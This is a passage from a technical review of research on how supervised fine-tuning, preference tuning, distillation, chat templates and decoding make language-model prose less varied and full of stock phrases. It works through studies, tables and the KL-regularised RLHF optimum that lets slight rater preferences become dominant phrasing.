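Nieth and colleagues developed a framework that evaluates each register separately. They gave seven instruct models a description of the situation instead of a text to continue. The prompt for a conversation described the speakers, their relationship and their topics, while the prompt for a news article contained a one-sentence summary. The other registers were introductions to research papers, wikiHow instructions and short stories.

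For each register, the team compared 600 texts from each model with 600 human texts on Biber's 67 features. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is based on the similarity between pairs of texts. Similarity is 1 when two texts have the same rate for every feature, and it falls towards 0 as the rates move apart.

MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

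If the model writes like people do, a model text and a human text are about as similar as two texts from the same source, and the measure is close to zero. Unlike a comparison of averages, the measure also detects differences in how widely texts vary and in which features occur together.

Two samples of human text rarely differed by more than about 0.0025. Every model differed from human text by more than this in every register, and showing the models up to three human examples usually helped only a little. The ranking of the models changed with the register. Alibaba's Qwen models were closest to human text in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B, an open Swiss model, was closest in research papers and instructions. Conversation was especially difficult for all seven models, which made it too informational and overused formal constructions such as "the person to whom I spoke".

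Every model used more participial clauses and nominalisations than people did in every register, except the Qwen models in stories. This is good evidence of a general shift. It also extends Reinhart and colleagues' findings to a different task, because the prompts contained no human text to imitate.

Each distance compares a model with people in a single register, so the distances don't show whether models flatten the differences between registers. Nieth and colleagues also measured how much texts vary within a register, by summing the variances of the 67 features. Models generally varied less than people in four registers and more in conversation. Variation within a register is a separate matter from flattening, since a model could write very uniform news and very uniform stories that are still quite different from each other. The missing test would compare the distance between a model's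 news and its stories with the distance between human news and human stories. The published texts would allow this, but the features would need a common scale, because the team standardised each register separately.

### Two generations of news writing

In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) studied one register in more grammatical detail. They had two groups of models write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles, given the headline and the first three words. The older group, from 2023, were base models from the LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral families. The newer group were instruct models: three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, a later Mistral model and GPT-4o. They compared each group's output with real paragraphs from the same period.

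The team used a computer grammar of English to label the constructions in every sentence and assign each word a lexical type, which describes how the word behaves in a sentence, for example as a verb that takes an object. They then calculated the entropy of each set of labels, much as one would for bundles. People used a wider variety of constructions than any model, and the newer models used fewer than the older ones. The older models used a wider variety of lexical types than people did, while the newer models used a narrower one. The human paragraphs barely changed between the two periods.

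Sentence length changed dramatically:

| | Average words and punctuation marks per sentence | Sentences of 15 or fewer | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, both periods | 22 | 32–33% | 12–13% |
| Older base models | 18–19 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| Newer instruct models | 26–30 | 1–4% | 2% |

The newer models also tended to leave out names, dates and measurements, and GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone. These details are among the main marks of news writing, so the paragraphs read less like news without them. Gude and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models to avoid inventing facts. A model given only a headline would have to make up any quotation, so some of these omissions may be sensible.

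The study cannot separate the effects of tuning from those of model generation, because all the older models are base models and all the newer ones are instruct models. The newer models may also have learned from web text that contains chatbot output. The two groups were prompted differently too. The older models were given only the headline and opening words to continue, while the newer ones were told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of two or three sentences, with no title or bullet points. These instructions alone could remove many fragments and short sentences.

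Even the closest pair differs in model version, tuning and prompt. In the older group, 38% of the sentences from Mistral's 7B model were short, compared with 4% in the newer group. To separate the effects of model generation and tuning, the team would need base and instruct versions from both generations, all writing from the same headlines. To separate the effects of tuning and the prompt, they would also need to give the instruct models the plain headline and opening words.

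Reinhart and colleagues compared base and instruct versions of Llama 3, which belong to the same model generation, and still found a large difference. Tuning is therefore a plausible cause of at least part of the change in news writing, but we can't tell from these data how much of the change it explains.

### Is imitation a fair test?

Assistants normally answer questions, and few users ask them to continue a memoir in the same style, so a poor imitation might show only that the task is unfamiliar. But in Milička and colleagues' benchmark, base models continue the same text more faithfully without any instructions, so the opening must contain enough information to show what style to use.

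That reply is only partly convincing, because base models are trained to continue text. The text-completion version of GPT-3.5 is a useful check because it is tuned but needs no instructions. It imitated the English texts very well at temperature 1 but came second to last at temperature 0. A tuned model may therefore keep much of its ability to vary its style but use it less when acting as an assistant. Testing more instruct models on plain text, without the usual chat format, would show how common this is.

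Nieth and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that continuing a text is too easy. The opening already contains the grammar of the register, so a model can copy it without knowing which style the situation calls for. Their prompts and those of Dentella and colleagues avoid this problem. Both studies still found that tuned models differ from people, but neither includes a base model.

The same style appears in editing, a more ordinary task. In an experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a model had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when the task called for minimal edits, models raised the rate of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. People revising essays typically changed the rate of each word class by less than 5%. Continuation tests alone therefore don't explain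 the shift towards nouns, although its size could differ between tasks.

### What bundle profiles would add

Grammatical counts show that a model uses many nominalisations, but not whether it keeps using the same ones. Two models could have the same rate of nominalisations even if one repeats the stock phrase "the development of the" in every article and the other uses 50 different nouns in the same pattern.

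A bundle profile lists the most common bundles in one register with their rates and dispersion. Comparing profiles could reveal both shift and flattening. A shifted model uses certain bundles more often than people do in every register. If a model is flattened, its profiles for different registers share more bundles than people's do. Suppose that people's 50 most common bundles in speech and in academic writing have five in common, while a model's have 20. The model then uses many of the same phrases in both, even if its nouns and verbs occur at normal rates.

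Reinhart and colleagues' texts are suitable for comparing registers. If the 8,290 texts are spread fairly evenly over the six types, each writer has about 690,000 words per type. In Bestgen's tests, that was enough to use a cut-off of ten occurrences per million for four-word bundles. The data include base and instruct versions of the same Llama models, so a researcher could check whether tuning makes the bundles in different text types more alike. They could also check whether phrases such as "a testament to the" appear as often in the models' podcasts as in their research articles.

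## Which stage of training causes the narrowing?

Both SFT and preference tuning can narrow a model's output, and which narrows it more seems to depend on the training data. The best evidence comes from open model families whose developers released the model from every training stage. That evidence is mostly about the variety of meanings and choices, because researchers who study overused words have usually compared only the base model with the finished one.

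### What a base-versus-instruct comparison leaves open

Suppose that "furthermore" appears in 12% of a base model's texts and 20% of the instruct model's. Several changes add up to that rise of eight points:

total change = change in SFT + change in preference tuning + change in any later training + effect of the prompt format

The comparison measures only the total change. SFT could account for all eight points, or it could lower the rate by three points before preference tuning raises it by 11. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by running the code, without judging which answer people prefer. Researchers also tend to prompt the two models differently.

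Comparing finished models from different companies leaves even more possible causes. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) attributes the overuse of em dashes to RLHF, partly because GPT-4.1 uses 10.6 per 1,000 words and Meta's Llama models use none. But those companies also use different SFT examples, which could produce the gap. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) calls RLHF "probably the decisive" source of "not X but Y". It cites Juzek and Ward's work on words such as "delve", which is consistent with a role for RLHF but doesn't establish the cause.

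### Two scores for overused words

Juzek and colleagues designed two scores to find overused words and estimate how much of the overuse arises after the base stage. They used 42,000 PubMed abstracts, 4,200 from each year from 2012 to 2021, and six pairs of base and instruct models. The models have four to eight billion parameters and come from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Yi 1.5 families.

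For each word, the team finds the share p of 50-word windows that contain it. If c of R windows contain the word, then

p = (c + ½) ÷ (R + 1)

The added half prevents a rare word from having a share of exactly zero. The Lexical Alignment Score (LAS) of a word is the model's share minus the human share:

LAS = p(model) − p(human)

A positive score means that the model overuses the word. To score a whole corpus of n words, the team combines the scores of all the words in it:

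corpus LAS = √((LAS₁² + LAS₂² + … + LASₙ²) ÷ n)

Squaring stops overuse of one word from cancelling underuse of another, and it gives large differences more weight.

The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) compares all three writers:

TPS = min(p(instruct) − p(human), p(instruct) − p(base)) − max(0, p(base) − p(human))

In the paper's example, a word appears in 10% of human windows, 12% of base windows and 20% of instruct windows. The instruct share is 0.10 above the human share and 0.08 above the base share. The TPS is the smaller of these two gaps minus the base model's excess over the human share, or 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. If the base share were 18%, the TPS would be 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06.

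When the base model already overuses a word, the formula subtracts that overuse twice, once through p(instruct) − p(base) and again at the end. The TPS is therefore a cautious way to rank words, but it doesn't measure how many points post-training added, which is eight in the example.

Post-training explains the overuse of some chatbot words but not others. "Suggest" has an average LAS of 0.093 in the instruct models, but it already has 0.096 in the base models, so post-training didn't cause its overuse. "Furthermore" has a LAS of 0.077 in the instruct models and a TPS of 0.075, so nearly all of its overuse appeared after the base stage. "Highlight", "additionally" and "crucial" are also among the 20 words with the highest TPS.

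Across all words, the instruct models were closer to human text than the base models were in five of the six families. On a further 8,400 abstracts, Falcon's corpus score fell from 0.0346 to 0.0306, while human text scored 0.0304. Llama was the exception, and its score rose slightly from 0.0331 to 0.0338. Base models overuse some words too, such as "also" and "that", and post-training reduced some of this overuse.

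The advantage weakened or reversed when the team counted only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). On this measure, the instruct model was further from human wording than its base model in four families. Post-training can therefore make a model's wording more human on average while making its content words, which readers are more likely to notice, less human.

The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of SFT. In the paper's example, the score would be 0.06 whether the share after SFT was 12% or 20%. One of the six pairs may not involve preference tuning. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, report that public descriptions of Mistral's instruct model mention SFT but no RLHF. If they are right, that model's TPS reflects SFT and the change of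 prompt.

Adding the SFT model to the comparison would solve much of this problem. If the word's share were 18% after SFT, SFT would account for six of the eight added points and later training for two. OLMo 2 has a public SFT version, so this comparison is already possible for one of the six families. Juzek and colleagues also suggest searching OLMo's public training data for the same patterns.

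### Three routes from one base model

Earlier studies of output diversity attributed its loss to different training stages. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF reduced variety within and across prompts in summaries but made no meaningful difference in instruction following, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). Later researchers attributed narrower stories to DPO and narrower reasoning to SFT.

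Karouzos and colleagues followed one family, Olmo 3, through all its stages. They tested 13 models with seven billion parameters. One was the base model, and the other 12 descended from it by one of three routes:

- The Think models learn to reason before they answer. Their SFT data contains about 2.3 million answers from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards follow.
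- The Instruct models answer directly. They go through the same three stages, but their SFT data comes from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

The 15 tasks range from news summaries, maths and code to stories and questions about values. The scores below measure how much the 16 answers to each prompt differ in meaning. If the base model's diversity is set at 100, the average changes were:

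| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Preference tuning accounts for about a third of the total loss in the Instruct models but has little effect in the Think models. Both routes use DPO, so knowing the method isn't enough to predict its effect.

Instruct SFT began from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62 points, so the −38 in the Instruct row is the net result of losing 62 points and regaining 24. It doesn't show what the Instruct data would have done to the base model. DPO might have removed more from the Instruct models because the two routes used different preference data, or because the Instruct models had more variety left to lose.

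Karouzos and colleagues believe Think narrowed so much in SFT because its examples came from only two teachers. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they didn't test it, and the Think and Instruct data differ in other ways, such as whether the examples include reasoning. Testing it would require training copies of the base model on the same number of answers, drawn from one, two or many teachers.

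The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are the Instruct results for four of them:

| Task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | −8 | −48 | −12 |
| Short stories | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Requests from real chatbot users | −61 | −2 | −1 |

In stories and ordinary requests, which are the most relevant to complaints about chatbot prose, most of the loss occurred during SFT on both routes. SFT is therefore a strong candidate for the cause of stock phrases too, although these scores measure meaning, and phrasing could change differently.

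RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but it improved the writing much less than the Think and Instruct routes did. A language model judging pairs of stories preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, and preferred those of the final Think and Instruct models 97% of the time. The developers didn't apply DPO directly to the base model, so none of the three routes isolates the effect of preference tuning.

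### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

Some loss of variety is welcome. If a base model gives 16 different answers to a sum and 15 are wrong, a model that gives the right answer every time has less variety and is better. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, once for all answers and once for the correct ones. The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

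share = fall in diversity among correct answers ÷ fall in diversity among all answers

For the final Instruct model, the published scores give these results:

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
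| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues' own summary gives 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. The large difference for MBPP makes that result uncertain, but the overall pattern is the same. The model lost variety on HumanEval mostly because it stopped writing programs that fail, while on IFEval it gave a narrower range of acceptable answers.

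This method can't be used on stories because they have no correct answers. Stock phrases are closer to the IFEval case, since leaving out "a testament to the" rarely makes an answer wrong. Removing bad answers could still make a phrase more common if the base model's good answers already contained it more often than its bad ones.

### Varied wording and stock phrases

Karouzos and colleagues describe the variety of word sequences as stable or rising while meanings converged. This is true of most tasks, but the word-sequence score ended below the base model's for both Think and Instruct on five of the 15: two maths tasks, two coding tasks and one set of news summaries.

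DPO usually raised this score, doing so on 12 tasks for the Instruct models and 13 for the Think models. Reinforcement learning then lowered it on nearly all of those tasks. If preference tuning concentrated every aspect of a model's wording, DPO should have lowered the score too.

The result is compatible with stock phrases because they barely change the score. The stories average about 700 words, so 16 of them contain about 11,200 four-word sequences. If every story included "a testament to the" once, 15 of those sequences would be repeats, and the share of distinct four-word sequences would fall by only about 0.001. But the phrase would occur about 1,400 times per million words, almost nine times its rate in AI Brown.

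The score also compares only answers to the same prompt, so it misses phrases that a model reuses across prompts. Counting bundles across prompts would reveal them. The existing answers may be suitable for this, but the researcher would have to use only one answer per prompt or account for the topic that answers to the same prompt share.

Karouzos and colleagues take their scores to mean that tuned models express the same content in varied words. They didn't test why this happens. Training examples and judges may reward a particular plan for an answer while leaving most of the wording free. Repetition loops in the base model's answers may also account for some of the rise.

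### Stage by stage in other models

Jang and colleagues measured a simpler kind of narrowing. They asked a model to choose among a few options with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and repeated the request 200 times. They then compared the model's choices with the target:

error = half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities

A model that always chooses A has an error of 0.30. For OLMo 2, the average over five such tasks rose at every stage:

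| Stage | Average error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | – |
| SFT | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| DPO | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.442 | 0.031 |

SFT and DPO increased the error by about the same amount. Mistral's error also more than doubled, from 0.20 to 0.45, apparently without RLHF. Longer training alone doesn't explain the increase, because Qwen2.5-Coder had trillions of tokens of extra pretraining and its error was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for its base model and 0.540 for the instruct model.

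To test the effect of SFT more directly, Jang and colleagues took the difference between OLMo 2's weights before and after SFT and added different amounts of it to the base model, keeping the prompt the same. The error rose from 0.236 with none of the update to 0.317 with all of it, and to 0.410 with 125%. This is strong evidence that the SFT update itself causes some of the concentration.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar progression in several open model families, including Zephyr, a Mistral model trained with SFT and then DPO. The probabilities for the first token of an answer became more concentrated at each stage. A preference for one option or first word could produce a stock phrase, though it isn't one itself.

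Yet SFT and DPO alone don't produce every chatbot habit. Peng and colleagues measured how often 12 open models from five families, including base, SFT and DPO versions, used the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction. Ten used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, about half the human rate. The highest rate among the 12 was 1.41, below that of every commercial model. Commercial models may use it more because of their developers' data, later training or some other difference, such as model size.

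### The method or the data?

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favor one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. Unless told which side to take, the models then almost always took the trained one, which the paper calls default collapse. This happened with SFT, RLHF and DPO. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data.

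The training used only multiple-choice questions, but the bias spread to answers in the models' own words. As training continued, the models also became worse at arguing for the other side when asked. These experiments show that one-sided training can narrow a model whichever method the developer uses, but they were about values, so the result may not apply to phrasing.

SFT and DPO may differ in how much they narrow a model's language. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) trained models repeatedly and found that traits often grew stronger with DPO but rarely with SFT. In one DPO run, a model with a trait called "bliss" ended up writing short, repetitive sentences. This may be because SFT trains a model to match the level of the trait in its examples, whereas DPO keeps pushing it away from the rejected answers.

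SFT can also restore variety. Skobelev and colleagues compared how often two answers to the same question match. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of a match is

C = p₁² + p₂² + …

Suppose people choose three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, while a model chooses them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. The chance that two answers match is 0.38 for people and 0.665 for the model, a ratio of 1.75. The model is too narrow if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

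The team tested four small instruct models on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was closer to 1. After SFT on about 3,000 human answers, all four came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Smaller amounts of training could make the ratio worse. The fourth model's ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

Before this extra training, two of the four models were too narrow on programming problems and two were too varied. SFT on human programs moved all four towards the human level. SFT therefore does not always cause narrowness, and not every instruct model is too narrow.

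Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model that matches its training examples closely enough must match their variety. This fits the hypothesis about Think's two teachers, since imitating two narrow writers should make a model's language narrow, while learning from many different people should not.

### Synthetic data from other models

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers of open models commonly train them on answers from closed commercial models. This is called distillation, and the model that supplies the answers is called the teacher.

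A model trained on another model's answers picks up that model's style, sometimes without its skill. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained copies of one model, the students, on different teacher models' answers to the same prompts. The students' answers and reasoning became about as long as their teachers'. But the student trained on answers from Kimi-K3, the strongest teacher, had the lowest test score, 19.7, compared with 22.8 for the best student.

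Stock phrases could spread in the same way, though that experiment didn't count them. Suppose judges at one company like "a testament to the", and preference tuning makes it common in that company's model. A second company then uses that model's answers for SFT, and the phrase appears in its model too. Counting the phrase after each stage of the second model's training would correctly show that SFT introduced it, but not that it came from the first company's preference tuning.

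Preference data can contain the same phrases, because models write many of the answers that judges compare. A researcher with access to the training data should therefore count a phrase in the SFT examples, the preferred answers and the rejected ones. If the phrase is equally common in the SFT examples and the SFT model's output, imitation is enough to explain it. If it becomes even more common during preference tuning and appears more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, preference tuning probably contributed.

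### Chat templates, system prompts and decoding

A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's answer. Base models usually receive plain text, so the template is another difference in comparisons between base and instruct models.

*The Price of Format* (2025) found that instruct models' answers varied less in meaning and topic with full chat templates than with simpler prompts. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked 14 models for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river or a weaver when the prompt used a chat template. Without the template, answers also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

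The weights were the same in both conditions, so the template affects variety. It probably does so because post-training taught the model to answer in a certain way after those markers. If so, the template triggers behavior learned in post-training and isn't an independent cause. Testing the base model with the template as well would help check this. Some of the added variety without the template might also come from worse answers, because the input format is unfamiliar to the model.

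The Think models also differ in format because they reason before answering. Karouzos and colleagues prevented this reasoning and report that diversity didn't recover. Their scores for individual tasks support this except in summarization, where the final model's diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts and from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The summaries also became much worse, so the added diversity may not be desirable.

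A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, can change a model's style without any training, as ChatGPT's 2023 prompt did in Milička and colleagues' benchmark. In Juzek and colleagues' study, only the instruct models received a system prompt, which told them to reply with only the continuation. That prompt probably has a small effect on words such as "furthermore", but the study has no condition to measure this.

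Decoding settings, such as temperature, can exaggerate narrowing. Juzek and colleagues always took the most probable token, so a small change in probability could turn a word the model never chose into one it always chose. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and checked its effect by rerunning the base model at its recommended temperature of 1. The base model's semantic diversity was only 11% lower at 0.6, which is far too little to explain a loss of 62%.

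Raising the temperature doesn't fully undo the narrowing. In some of Jang and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, the model favored one option so strongly that recovering a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's service allows at most 2.

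## How can a slight preference turn into a dominant phrase?

Preference tuning multiplies the odds that a model uses a phrase by an amount that grows exponentially with judges' preference for it. When the penalty for departing from the reference model is weak, even a very small preference, such as 52% of judges favoring answers with the phrase, can put it in almost every answer rather than in about 52% of them.

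### Balancing reward and penalty

RLHF looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of ln(tuned probability ÷ reference probability) over the tuned model's answers. β sets the strength of the penalty, and developers typically choose a value between 0.01 and 0.1 (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, 2025).

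Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best policy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) gives the example of two answers that 51% and 49% of people prefer. An accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher, so a model trained only for reward never gives the second. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had already shown, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, that training only for reward collapses a language model. They argue that the penalty makes training resemble updating a belief, where the reference model is the starting point and the reward is the evidence.

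To find the optimum with a penalty, imagine moving a little probability from answer B to answer A. Write π for the tuned model's probabilities and π_ref for the reference model's. The move gains r(A) − r(B) in reward and adds this much to the penalty:

β × (ln(π(A) ÷ π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B) ÷ π_ref(B)))

At the optimum the gain equals the cost, since otherwise another small move would improve the result. Rearranging gives

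π(A) ÷ π(B) = (π_ref(A) ÷ π_ref(B)) × e^((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β)

The same relation holds for every pair of answers, so the probability of any answer y is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO has the same optimum.

Now suppose that A and B are the same answer, except that A contains "a testament to the" and B has plainer wording. Tuning multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^(reward difference ÷ β). The rule that converts reward differences into judges' choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model, also works in reverse. If a share p of judges prefer A, the reward difference is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and so

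odds multiplier = (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1 ÷ β)

This is the judges' odds raised to the 10th power when β is 0.1, and to the 100th power when β is 0.01.

### Do people prefer the overused words?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether people prefer text that contains the words instruct models overuse. To find those words, they cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves. Each model wrote over two million words. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the instruct model's, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and all but one of them were also more common in its text than in the real second halves.

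They then made pairs of abstracts on the same subject. GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and the instruct model wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. Juzek and Ward kept those of 90 to 110 words and dropped any with notorious words such as "realm", which left 8,710. They scored each abstract by adding up the scores of its words:

score of a word = percentage increase from base to instruct ÷ 1,000

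For each subject, they paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring abstracts and kept the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps and similar lengths. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries there where English is an official or widely used language. About 90% were from Africa. They asked each person to choose the better abstract in 20 pairs and answer five control questions. They excluded 11 people who completed too few items, 158 who failed the attention checks and 18 who answered too quickly to have read the texts. The remaining 213 raters gave 4,039 usable ratings, 52.4% of which favored the high-scoring abstract.

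If raters had no preference, the chance of a difference this large would be below 1%, according to a chi-squared test. But that test treats the ratings as independent, even though the same people judged the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between raters and between pairs, but the test they report from it compares the preference with zero instead of 50%, the value that would mean no preference. Their published figures imply a 95% interval from 49.3% to 55.5%, so the raters may have had no average preference.

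One use of "nuanced" adds 8.3 to an abstract's score, more than the average total for the high-scoring abstracts. But when the high-scoring abstract contained the word, raters chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put raters off, as "delve" does. If the judges behind Llama's training had also disliked the word, preference tuning should have made it rarer, yet its use rose more than any other word's. Those judges may have had different tastes, or the word may have come from SFT.

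### What 52.4% could become

Suppose that 52.4% were the true preference for answers with a single phrase. The reward difference would be ln(0.524 ÷ 0.476), or about 0.096. If it were the same in every answer, the phrase would become this common at the optimum:

| β | Odds multiplied by | If 1% of the reference model's answers have the phrase | If 10% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% | 23% |
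| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% | 43% |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

Within the usual range of β, the same slight preference can therefore have a modest effect or an overwhelming one.

This example illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate any phrase's reward, because the two abstracts in each of Juzek and Ward's pairs differed in many words and perhaps in sentence structure. The exponent also magnifies errors in the measured preference. At a β of 0.1, the interval from 49.3% to 55.5% gives a multiplier from 0.8 to 9.

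A phrase that starts out rare needs a larger reward to become dominant. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, calculate the reward difference at which a rare answer becomes as probable as a common one:

reward difference = β × ln(π_ref(common) ÷ π_ref(rare))

If the reference model uses the plainer wording 20 times as often as the stock phrase, judges must prefer the stock phrase 57% of the time for the tuned model to use both equally often at a β of 0.1. At a β of 0.01, 50.7% is enough.

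### A preference for typical text

Judges may reward a phrase simply because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and find easily processed text more truthful. They use a base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

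r(y) = true quality of y + α × ln π_ref(y)

They also include a noise term, which cancels because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. A positive α means that judges give extra credit for typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α ÷ β) × e^(true quality of y ÷ β)

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters. Its exponent is greater than 1, so tuning makes the most typical answer even more common, much as a lower temperature would.

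To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from another base model, GLM 4.5. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs.

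These results are consistent with typicality bias, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful. The test on the other four datasets does not control for correctness, and GPT-4 made the judgements in one of them, UltraFeedback.

The size of the effect is also easy to overstate. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For example, a reference model might use three equally good phrases 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Putting the α estimate of 0.57 straight into the formula with a β of 0.1 gives an exponent of 6.7, which raises the most common phrase from 50% to 97%. But for 100-token answers, the estimate has to be divided by 100, which lowers the exponent to 1.057 and raises the phrase only to 51%. Even with a β of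 0.01, it rises only to 59%.

Typicality bias also favours phrases that the reference model already uses often. "A testament to the" is rare or absent in base models, so the bias could make it dominant only if SFT had first made it common.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt that asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. They reason that a model tends to give the most typical reply, which is the most typical joke when the user asks for one joke and a varied list when the user asks for a distribution. In one example, a model continued a story from "Without a goodbye". With ordinary prompts, three stories all began with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, the stories were about an email from an old friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses during a set.

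Across poems, stories and jokes, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes 1.83 with ordinary prompts and 3.01 with the new prompt. Most of that gain came from asking for several jokes at once, since a plain request for five scored 2.93. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems, which scored 1.90 with ordinary prompts, 2.07 with a plain list and 2.39 with probabilities.

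The results show that a tuned model can still produce much of the variety that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. They are weak evidence that typicality bias caused the narrowing, because the prompt might work whatever the cause. More varied subjects also do not guarantee fresher phrasing. One of the poems that Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate the method contains the line "A testament to what we dare".

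### Does the objective itself favour collapse?

Better judges and a better reward model would not necessarily prevent narrowing. Xiao and colleagues prove that even with a perfect reward model, the tuned model inherits a bias from the reference model. If judges are evenly split between two phrases and the reference model uses one of them 90% of the time, the tuned model will also use it 90% of the time, whatever the value of β.

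In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference model gives one answer almost no probability and tuning cannot correct this. When they drew two answers to the same prompt from Llama 2 7B, the reference model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preference was more evenly split. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every added token makes an answer less probable. Length would matter less in a choice between two short phrases.

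Slocum and colleagues are more concerned with how tuning exaggerates majority opinion. If 80% of judges prefer one answer and 20% the other, and the reference model gives both equal probability, the optimally tuned model at a β of 0.1 gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. They expect the same to happen with synonyms, so that a model nearly always uses one of two interchangeable words. That requires judges to clearly prefer one word, or the penalty to be very weak. If 51% prefer a word, its odds rise only 1.5-fold at a β of 0.1, but 55-fold at 0.01. If judges have no preference, the ratio between the two words stays the same as in the reference model.

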